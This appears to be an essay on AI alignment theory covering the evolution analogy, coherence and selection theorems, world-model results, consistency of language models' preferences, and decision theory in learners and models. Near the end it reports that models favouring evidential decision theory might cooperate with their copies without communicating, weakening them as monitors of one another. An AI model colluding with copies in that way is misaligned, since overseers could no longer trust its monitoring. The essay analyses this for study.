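Two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, argue that evolution built a learning process rather than the contents of anyone's mind. That process consists of a plan for the brain, rules for changing its connections, and signals such as pain and pleasure that guide the changes. On their account, an adult's beliefs and goals come from a lifetime of learning. The size of the genome partly supports this view. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. If evolution is compared with training a neural network, the genome corresponds to the architecture and reward function,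 which developers write, and the brain's connections correspond to the trained weights. A step of selection may mathematically resemble a step of gradient descent, but selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes the weights.

Evolution could affect a person's goals only indirectly, with feedback once a generation, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the circuits behind a network's behaviour many thousands of times while they are forming. Pope adds that people today grow up in a world with contraception and learn from its rewards, rather than having minds that were trained on the savannah and then released into that world. A prehistoric adult and a modern one are therefore more like two training runs with the same reward function and different data than like one model before and after release. On this reading, contraception shows that a reward which once tracked reproduction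 no longer does, which in AI terms is a failure of outer alignment.

The strength of the argument depends on how much of the mind is learned. Some evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, think that much of it is innate. If they are right, selection shaped people's goals more directly, and the original comparison between evolution and training is stronger. The comparison would also be stronger if developers trained systems that do most of their learning after release, because training would then shape a learning process, as evolution did.

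Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, argues that evolution had no target at all. On this view, fitness is only a measure of selection, and selection favoured many specific traits, such as a taste for sweet food, sexual desire and affection for children, each of which spread in some particular environment. Early humans didn't know about genes, so none of them wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, and selection could not favour that wish. People who enjoy sex and love their children are doing much of what selection favoured, whether or not they use contraception.

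This is a good reason not to describe people as failures by evolution's standards, but it is less reassuring about AI. Developers do have a target, and their training also works by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well in the situations that arose. If the criterion for keeping a trait need not become an organism's goal, the reward need not become a trained system's goal either. Byrnes accepts that a system trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily want to maximise its reward, or even know what the reward is. Learning within a human lifetime is a closer parallel to this training than evolution is, and it gives mixed evidence. People come to want many things that their brains reward, but they also refuse drugs that they expect to be intensely pleasurable.

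The human case shows that an outer process can produce a planner whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped it, and that the difference can stay hidden until circumstances change. We cannot infer from it how likely this is in AI, or how large the difference would be, because it is a single case, and evolution works differently from AI training. Reliable contraception did not exist while human desires were evolving, so selection could not act on how people would use it. Developers, however, can deliberately include comparable temptations in training. Hubinger and colleagues think this could help, but warn that ruling out every simpler alternative objective gets exponentially harder as the intended objective becomes more complex.

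Human evolution is not evidence for deceptive alignment. Our ancestors did not know that selection was shaping them, and none of them had children in order to protect their other goals from it.

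## What must a system be like to do well under selection?

Experiments on particular networks show what training produced in those cases. Theorists have also asked what systems must have in common if a process keeps only the ones that do well. A well-known answer from decision theory is that they will behave as if they were maximising a utility function.

### Expected utility and the money pump

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. The usual modern list has four:

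- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than having B for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is.

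An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. Suppose A has a utility of 10, B has 6 and C has 0. The agent will prefer a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, with an expected utility of 7, to B for certain. It will prefer B for certain to a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C, with an expected utility of 5. The agent need not calculate any of this, as long as its choices match this pattern. The theorem does not specify how to work out the probabilities when other agents can copy or predict the choice.

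The usual argument for why an agent would meet these conditions is that it would otherwise lose money. For example, a trader might prefer an orange to an apple, a pear to an orange, and an apple to a pear, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. If the trader starts with an apple and $10, it has an orange and $9 after one trade, a pear and $8 after two, and the original apple and $7 after three. Someone could repeat the cycle until the trader's money ran out, so philosophers call this a money pump.

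Some writers conclude from this that strong enough selection should remove every AI agent that a money pump could exploit, because competition and training punish agents that throw away resources. The remaining agents should act as if they maximise expected utility, and we could use that to predict their behaviour. According to Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher Adam Bales splits this argument into three claims and rejects all of them: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict agents that maximise expected utility.

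### Will selection remove exploitable agents?

Companies compete hard, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's preferences are consistent. More intelligence does not reliably make choices more consistent either. Harris cites evidence that animals choose more consistently than humans do.

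Selection can only act against losses that happen. If a $3 money pump turns up once in a million decisions, and checking for one costs a cent per decision, an agent that always checks spends $10,000 to save $3. Bales adds that avoiding every possible form of exploitation is computationally intractable. An agent that did avoid them all could still lose everything to someone who knew more about the stock market, because "exploitation" in the technical sense covers only guaranteed losses that result from the pattern of an agent's preferences.

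Bales accepts that AI might approximately avoid exploitation in situations where exploitation is a likely threat, such as dealings with people and other agents. This prediction is more modest and more believable than the original one.

### Avoiding sure losses without a utility function

Continuity is the weak point in the second claim. Consider an agent that always puts saving lives first and uses money only to break ties. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades to a guaranteed loss. But it would pay a million dollars for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a life, and no ordinary utility function can represent an agent that would pay that much for any chance, however small. Bales calls this quasi-exploitability and sees no strong reason to expect AI to avoid it. One possible reply is to use a richer theory in which utilities are lists of numbers,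 compared one entry at a time.

Completeness can fail too. Suppose a firm trades only when both its partners agree, and the first cares only about profit and the second only about free time. Each option is a pair (profit, free time). The first partner vetoes a swap from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and the second vetoes the reverse. The firm is not indifferent between the two options, because an indifferent firm holding (1, 3) would accept (4, 1), which improves on (3, 1), and the second partner vetoes that swap as well. No single ranking of the options fits these choices, because they depend on what the firm already has. Yet no series of trades can exploit the firm, since every trade it accepts benefits at least one partner and harms neither.

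The researcher John Wentworth concludes that agents with internal state can have several utility functions at once. Such an agent's strategy need only be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy scores higher on one of its utility functions without scoring lower on another.

The firm can still miss gains because of its vetoes, however. Suppose it will receive one of two offers with equal probability: 10 more units of profit for 1 less of free time, or 10 more units of free time for 1 less of profit. It will refuse either one. If the partners had agreed beforehand to accept whichever came, each would gain 4.5 units on average. Selection for average results would therefore favour firms whose partners fix an exchange rate in advance, and those firms behave much more like maximisers of a single utility function. This creates some pressure towards having one, but the pressure comes from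 missed gains rather than money pumps, and it depends on which offers arrive.

### What a utility function predicts

As with goals, we can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour. The fruit trader's utility function could assign a high value to swapping fruit in a circle. Bales's general method assigns 0 to every outcome except the one the agent will bring about. We can't use the resulting function to predict what the agent will do, because we have to know the outcome before we can construct it.

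The money-pump argument has content only if we decide beforehand what counts as an outcome, for example how much fruit and money the trader ends up with. We might use what we know of an AI's training to decide this and to guess the AI's utilities. Bales replies that our predictions would then come from our assumptions about training, and the utility function would add little.

### Wentworth's programme

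Results about coherent preferences belong to a wider class, which Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposes as a research programme. A selection theorem identifies what kind of agent some process will favour across a broad range of environments. The process could be natural selection, training or the pursuit of profit. Wentworth wants such theorems to answer three questions about an agent:

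| Question | Answer from the coherence theorems |
|---|---|
| What are its parts? | A utility function and a probability distribution |
| How do the parts connect to each other and to the world? | Observations update the probabilities, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility |
| How do the parts relate to the physical system? | The system behaves as if it had them |

The third answer is the least satisfying because a developer wants to know whether the network contains something they can find and change, and an "as if" description does not settle that. The theorem also assumes that the agent interacts with the world only through well-defined bets.

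A selection theorem has to state a class of environments, a standard of success and a structure that follows from meeting the standard. It doesn't have to describe the selection process. The coherence theorems, for instance, show only that any incoherent strategy does worse than some alternative, and we have to assume separately that selection will find that alternative. Most selection theorems cover a single feature of an agent, though Wentworth hopes that they will eventually combine into a few fundamental ones. Wentworth would also like to turn into a theorem the biological observation that animals that stay in one place seldom evolve brains.

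A reviewer of the essay compares the programme to the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing pairs must make at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, or 22 for a list of 10, regardless of the program or computer. The reviewer hopes for equally general guarantees about safety but complains that the coherence theorems describe a type of agent that real systems may not resemble.

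The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early attempt to prove that capable systems need a model of the world. It is famous for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but it proves something weaker. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Doing the same thing in every state counts as a fixed response, so the "model" may contain no information about the system.

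### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) obtained a more substantial result in *General agents contain world models* by requiring the agent to achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of those probabilities.

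A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A maximum goal depth *n* and a failure rate δ describe the agent's competence. On every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent achieves some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

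To see how an outsider could read a world model from such an agent's choices, suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and the door closes again after each push. We offer the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then push ten times and have the door open at most *k* times;
- raise its right arm, then push ten times and have the door open more than *k* times.

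The robot's first movement commits it to one result, so a competent robot must start with the arm for the more likely result. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and its left arm when *k* is 3 or more. Dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

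If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each push takes two subgoals and the arm movement takes one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. With *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.153. For 100 pushes, or depth 201, it is at most 0.048. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. If δ is 0.9 but the agent stays within that failure rate up to depth 2,001, the error is at most 0.046.

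Rare events are an exception. For an event with a 1% probability, the bound at depth 201 is also about 1%, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. This matters for safety because many of the accidents that developers most want an AI to foresee are rare.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. If every action had the same effect, for example, any choice would be optimal whether the chance of success was 1% or 99%, so an observer could not infer the chance from the choice.

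They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, and the researchers then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then stopped falling, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' own ignorance. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formal bound is useless here, but the method still worked because the agents did fairly well on average.

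The researchers built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a model when an agent has one. It does not test whether goals force a system to learn one.

"Contain" also has a special meaning in the paper's title, which is that someone could compute the probabilities from the agent's policy. The theorem does not show that the agent stores them in a recognisable form or uses them to plan. Researchers investigate those questions with experiments on the insides of game-playing networks. Levine makes the same point about an earlier theorem, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, and adds that we cannot infer both a goal and a world model from behaviour alone. For example, someone who takes the coast road may want to arrive early and believe it is faster, or want a view and believe it is slower. The theorem avoids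 this problem because the experimenter sets the goal, so it shows something about what a capable agent must know but not what the agent wants.

### Weaker assumptions

Richens and colleagues state their theorem for an agent that never acts at random, observes its whole environment and is competent at every goal up to some depth, although their proof uses only a small set of those goals. Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions.

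*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, the agent could pick an arm by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing. The result also covers an agent that cannot see which state it is in, though Cifuentes points out that this is less impressive than it sounds. For such an agent, the best strategy for the test goals is to choose the right first move and then wander at random, and it can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it would not need to know the underlying world.

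Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies what an agent must remember, assuming only that it does well on average. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance of following one and a 10% chance of following the other. An agent that remembers which history occurred can win 90% of its bets on the event. If its memory treats the histories alike, it must bet the same way after both and wins half its bets on average, which is 44% below the best possible rate. If such bets are common enough, good average performance requires a memory that distinguishes the histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers a related case, in which the agent must infer from experience how its environment works.

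How much the agent must know depends on the tests. A single bet on each event shows only whether the agent should put the event's probability above or below one half, so Nayebi needs bets at many odds to recover the probability itself. An agent need not make distinctions that no task tests. *What Capable Agents Must Know* also proves that tasks that fall into separate blocks favour memory that keeps the distinctions relevant to each block. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives only a partial world model from average competence over a set of tasks.

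The assumption of uniform competence is the hardest to defend. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is less than optimal and acts only on the current state, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each step is only 37% as likely to complete 100 steps in a row.

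They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. In tests on a small grid with 100 attempts per goal, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, while the earlier bound allowed 5.31%. In a simulated maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. But to certify a transition, developers must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. They can get this information in a simulator but often not in the real world.

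There is also some evidence of world models in agents that were not built to have one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts a world model from agents that learn only how much future reward to expect from each action. Across networks of different sizes trained on just four goals for a simulated robot arm, agents that earned more reward tended to yield more accurate models (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98). Policies trained inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three tasks. The method uses the agent's internal estimates of reward as well as its choices, so it needs more access than the method of Richens and colleagues.

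All these results depend on how strong and how broad the pressure is. Pressure is strong when it requires a low failure rate, and broad when it requires that rate across a wide range of goals. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs *n* test goals for each probability. Even their toy environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so ten goals for each would make 20,000. No training run covers the real world so evenly. We should expect a trained system to have accurate knowledge where its tasks required it, but we have no guarantee that its knowledge is accurate elsewhere.

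### How consistent are language models' preferences?

The coherence argument predicts that more capable systems will have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across 23 language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Larger models were also more decisive, and a single set of utilities fitted their choices better.

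*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But the paper also reports that what a model says it prefers does not necessarily motivate its behaviour.

Models do less well on a harder test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed on a given outcome and alternative if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

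| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason. Larger models did not reliably do better, since the middle-sized model did best both times. The test is strict because one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. It is also lenient in one respect, since a model that rejects all seven every time passes. Another AI model wrote the versions, although people reviewed them and a separate model checked their order.

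The two sets of results are compatible because a ranking can be reliable over large differences and unreliable over small ones. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will usually differ a lot, so they are easy to rank, whereas neighbouring versions of one outcome differ only slightly. A money pump needs only these small differences, provided that the agent will pay something for each swap.

Other papers examine consistency in narrower settings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's choices must meet before we can read them as stable preferences. For example, if two labels stand for the same option, the model should be equally likely to pick either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that when models estimated a person's preferences from a description, their answers about single items and about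 pairs of priced offers did not fit one set of dollar values. This is a problem for any software that relies on such answers to make purchases.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices between gambles. It found only a few clear violations of transitivity, all in versions that developers had trained further for chat or for following instructions. The extra training had, if anything, made these choices less consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection in general removes cyclic preferences. The result makes sense if selection removes only the faults that its tasks expose, since training a model as an assistant seldom involves choices between gambles.

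Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a reward signal in future training. This would supply the pressure towards consistency that the money-pump argument relies on. It might also make a model's choices easier to predict, but it would not determine which values the model became consistent about.

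## Which decision rules do evolution and learning favour?

An agent that maximises expected utility must still decide which probabilities to use. Decision theorists disagree about which to use when a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect, such as what a copy of the agent will do. Natural selection and training can each favour one side's answer, but not always the same side's.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

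The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only box B. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick argued that two ways of reasoning about the problem both seem valid. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only box B.

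Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The money is already in box B or it isn't, and the agent's choice can't change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the chance that box B is full, so CDT recommends taking both.

The same conflict arises without a predictor in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player's payoffs might be:

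| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy in the same situation, either both will cooperate and get 3 each or both will defect and get 1 each, so EDT recommends cooperating. Defenders of CDT accept that agents who follow EDT earn more in such cases, but reply that the payoffs favour a certain kind of agent and that it is too late to become one by the time of the choice.

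### When like meets like

This reply has less force for natural selection, because selection acts on kinds of agent. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, connected the dispute to evolution. If animals pair up at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of meeting a cooperator, and a strategy's fitness is its average payoff against the whole population. If like tends to meet like, fitness depends on the chance of meeting each strategy given the animal's own strategy. Skyrms pointed out that Richard Jeffrey calculates expected value the same way in *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT.

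Suppose that each player meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

cooperators: 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*x*

defectors: 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*.

Cooperators are ahead by 3*r* − 1 − (1 − *r*)*x*. When they are very rare, *x* is close to 0, so they can invade a population of defectors if *r* is above 1/3. Their lead shrinks as they spread, falling to 4*r* − 2 when nearly everyone cooperates, so they do better at every frequency if *r* is above 1/2. Between the two thresholds, the population settles at a mixture. With *r* = 0.4, for example, a third of the population cooperates and both types average 1.8.

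These thresholds are Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, in another form. Here *r* is again relatedness in the broad sense, since a cooperator is more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator, and the difference in probability is *r*. When cooperators are rare, the cost *c* is 1 point (cooperating against a defector earns 0 instead of 1) and the benefit *b* of having a partner who also cooperates is 3, so the rule becomes 3*r* > 1. When cooperators are common, *c* is 2 (cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 instead of 5) and *b* is 4 (a defector earns 1 instead of 5 when its partner also defects), so the rule becomes 4*r* > 2. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5, *c* would be 1 and *b* would be 3 at every frequency of cooperators, and the threshold would always be 1/3.

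The result does not show that EDT is the correct theory of rational choice. A mutant that defects among cooperating siblings does gain 2 points, as CDT implies. But its offspring inherit the habit and tend to meet one another, and their losses also affect whether the habit spreads. Cooperation also lasts only while something, such as families staying together, makes individuals more likely to meet others of their own type.

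### When luck is shared

Members of a type can share luck as well as behaviour. Suppose a type of plant multiplies by 1.5 in wet years and by 0.6 in dry years, both kinds of year are equally likely, and all its members have the same weather. On average, it grows by a factor of 1.05 a year. A rival type exactly replaces itself every year, so maximising expected offspring would mean choosing the first type.

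Yet one wet year and one dry year together multiply the first type by 0.9. Its long-run growth factor per year is the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. After 50 wet years and 50 dry ones, the type has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size. Its expected size after a century is more than 130 times the original, but this average comes from a few extremely lucky histories, and the type has only about a 14% chance of having grown at all. In the long run, the constant type almost always outnumbers it.

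If each plant's luck were independent, good and bad results would average out within each year, and a large population of the risky type would grow steadily by 5% a year. An individual plant faces the same gamble in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on its own number of offspring can predict what selection favours.

A type that mixes the two strategies does better still. If a quarter of its members take the risk each year and the rest play safe, it multiplies by 1.125 in wet years and 0.9 in dry ones, which gives a geometric mean of about 1.006. An agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a random choice between two options strictly above both of them. So if outcomes are measured by its own offspring, a plant that randomises in this way violates the independence condition.

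We can repair the account by measuring each plant's offspring relative to the population's average growth that year, because an extra seedling adds more to a type's share in a dry year. In a population with the best mixture, the risky plant's expected score is ½(1.5/1.125 + 0.6/0.9) = 1, and the safe plant's is ½(1/1.125 + 1/0.9) = 1. Randomising therefore scores as well as either choice. But a plant's utility now depends on what the rest of the population does.

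Biologists often treat an organism as an agent whose goal is survival or reproduction and whose traits are its strategies. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha considers whether this is mere anthropomorphism or is scientifically useful. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that it is useful only where there is "unity of purpose", meaning that a single goal, normally the organism's fitness, explains what the parts do. Organisms usually have this unity, though it can break down, as in mice with the selfish *t* haplotype. Genes and groups usually lack it.

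Unity of purpose justifies looking for one goal, but is not enough to identify it. The plants in the example have no internal conflict, yet they do not maximise their expected number of offspring. To predict what selection will produce, we also need to know which individuals interact and whose luck is correlated.

### Learning when the environment reacts to the policy

In reinforcement learning, the environment can also respond to the kind of agent it contains. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing one at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the test will probably favour careful driving. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they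 always drive carefully, people start to cut them off. The cars then lose time and some of the safety benefit.

The researchers studied value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its individual choices. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the average rewards are

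one box: 10*p*

two boxes: 10*p* + 5.

An agent that takes one box with probability *p* earns an average reward of 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to take one box every time, for a reward of 10. But when *p* = 0.9, taking one box yields 9 and taking two yields 14, so the agent starts to take two boxes more often. As *p* falls, both rewards fall, but taking two boxes always yields 5 more. A learner that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on taking two boxes every time, for a reward of 5.

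Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions it rates highest. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is not ratifiable, so such a learner cannot converge to it.

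The condition is weaker for a learner that stops exploring, because its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The theorem therefore no longer rules out an agent that always takes one box and never finds out what taking two would pay. The details of the prediction also matter. If the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice, and not just the probability of each choice, taking one box is followed by more money than taking two. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, so a standard value-based learner should learn to take one box.

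When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that draws its moves from the same policy, a policy is ratifiable if neither player could gain by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the only ratifiable policy is to defect every time. The learner gets 1 point instead of 3 because it compares single actions while its opponent's policy stays the same. Selection favours cooperation in a population where like always meets like, because it compares whole types, each with the partners it tends to meet.

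A ratifiable policy can be a poor one, even when the best policy is also ratifiable. Suppose two players each get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and 0 if they choose differently. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, so a learner could settle on it and get 1 instead of 2.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the paper's version of a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the traveller's policy and has already gone to one of the cities, choosing each with the same probability as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and it is also the best one. A common type of learner picks the action it currently rates highest, except for rare experiments, so its policy can never be an even mix. It keeps switching cities as the other one comes to look safer.

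Another type of learner, called softmax, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value, so it can mix. In simulations of a slightly altered version, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, it reliably found that policy if its preference for higher-valued actions strengthened slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, and learning pushes an agent near that policy away from it. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never converge there. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, if a loss subtracts ten times as much as a win adds. In their simulations of this game, the learners kept cycling between moves.

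These results all concern learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner that assigns values directly to policies will usually converge to the policy that EDT recommends. They leave open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without relying on such value estimates. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

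The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that seeks a high score from an overseer who calculates the expected value of each act, so the agent's choice can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. Suppose an overseer who follows EDT watches an agent play Newcomb's problem and gives the score before anyone opens box B. Taking one box causes the agent to get a higher score, so even an agent that follows CDT will take one box. If the overseer instead waits and bases the score on the money the agent actually receives, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory.

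### What language models choose

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) trained a language model from Moonshot. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The post considers training that samples a group of the model's attempts and scores each by its average result against the others. If eight attempts in a group of ten cooperate, each cooperator scores 5/9 and each defector 16/9. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though every attempt would score 1 if all ten cooperated. As the title reports, the model moved towards causal decision theory.

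Released models show a different trend. A 2024 dataset contains Newcomb-like problems and a separate test of whether a model can work out what CDT and EDT recommend. Models that did better on this test also tended to choose what EDT recommends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that recent Claude models show the same pattern and agree with EDT more when they use more computation to answer.

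EDT may not be the best description of what these models do. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor. FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and the copy, but not about XOR blackmail. Suppose that a firm faces a 1% risk of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the firm will pay, or there is a scandal and the firm won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because payment would be evidence that there is no scandal. But a firm with a policy of paying loses $100.5 million on average, since it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, while a firm with a policy of refusing loses only $1.5 million. FDT recommends refusing, as does CDT.

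Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly considered FDT or a related theory. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This is only weak evidence of how the model would act when something is at stake. In its answer on XOR blackmail, the model named the paper that introduced the problem and worked out the expected answer.

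Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested choices instead of opinions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never above that.

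To model this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues suppose that a player considering a change of strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise to keep its current strategy. Setting *b* = 0 gives ordinary game theory, and *b* = 1 gives EDT's treatment of an exact copy. In their game, cooperation by both players is the only stable result once *b* is above 1/2. If we apply the same test to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and allow only complete switches between acts, defection stops being stable above 1/3 and cooperation becomes stable above 1/2. The first is also the threshold at which cooperators can invade a population, and the second is the threshold at which they do better at every frequency.

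The models judged poorly whether a similarity score was meaningful. When researchers told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. The models also overrated their similarity to others. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers agreed so rarely that, when given the rate of agreement as their score, the models almost always defected. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher and the models often cooperated.

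More capable models lean away from CDT, even though training on individual actions seems to favour it. This is probably because little of their training has involved games against copies of themselves, so the pressure seen in the Kimi experiment has been weak, while the text they learn from includes arguments for EDT and FDT. More training among copies could reverse the trend, depending on how developers assign the reward. Anthropic notes that the outcome matters for oversight, because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which would make them less reliable as monitors of one another.

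### Agents inside the world they reason about

CDT and EDT both assume that an agent can say what would happen if it took each available act. Demski and Garrabrant argue that how to do this is an unsolved problem for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. That world includes the agent's own program, and if the agent knows the program well enough to work out what it will do, it is unclear what "if I did something else" means.

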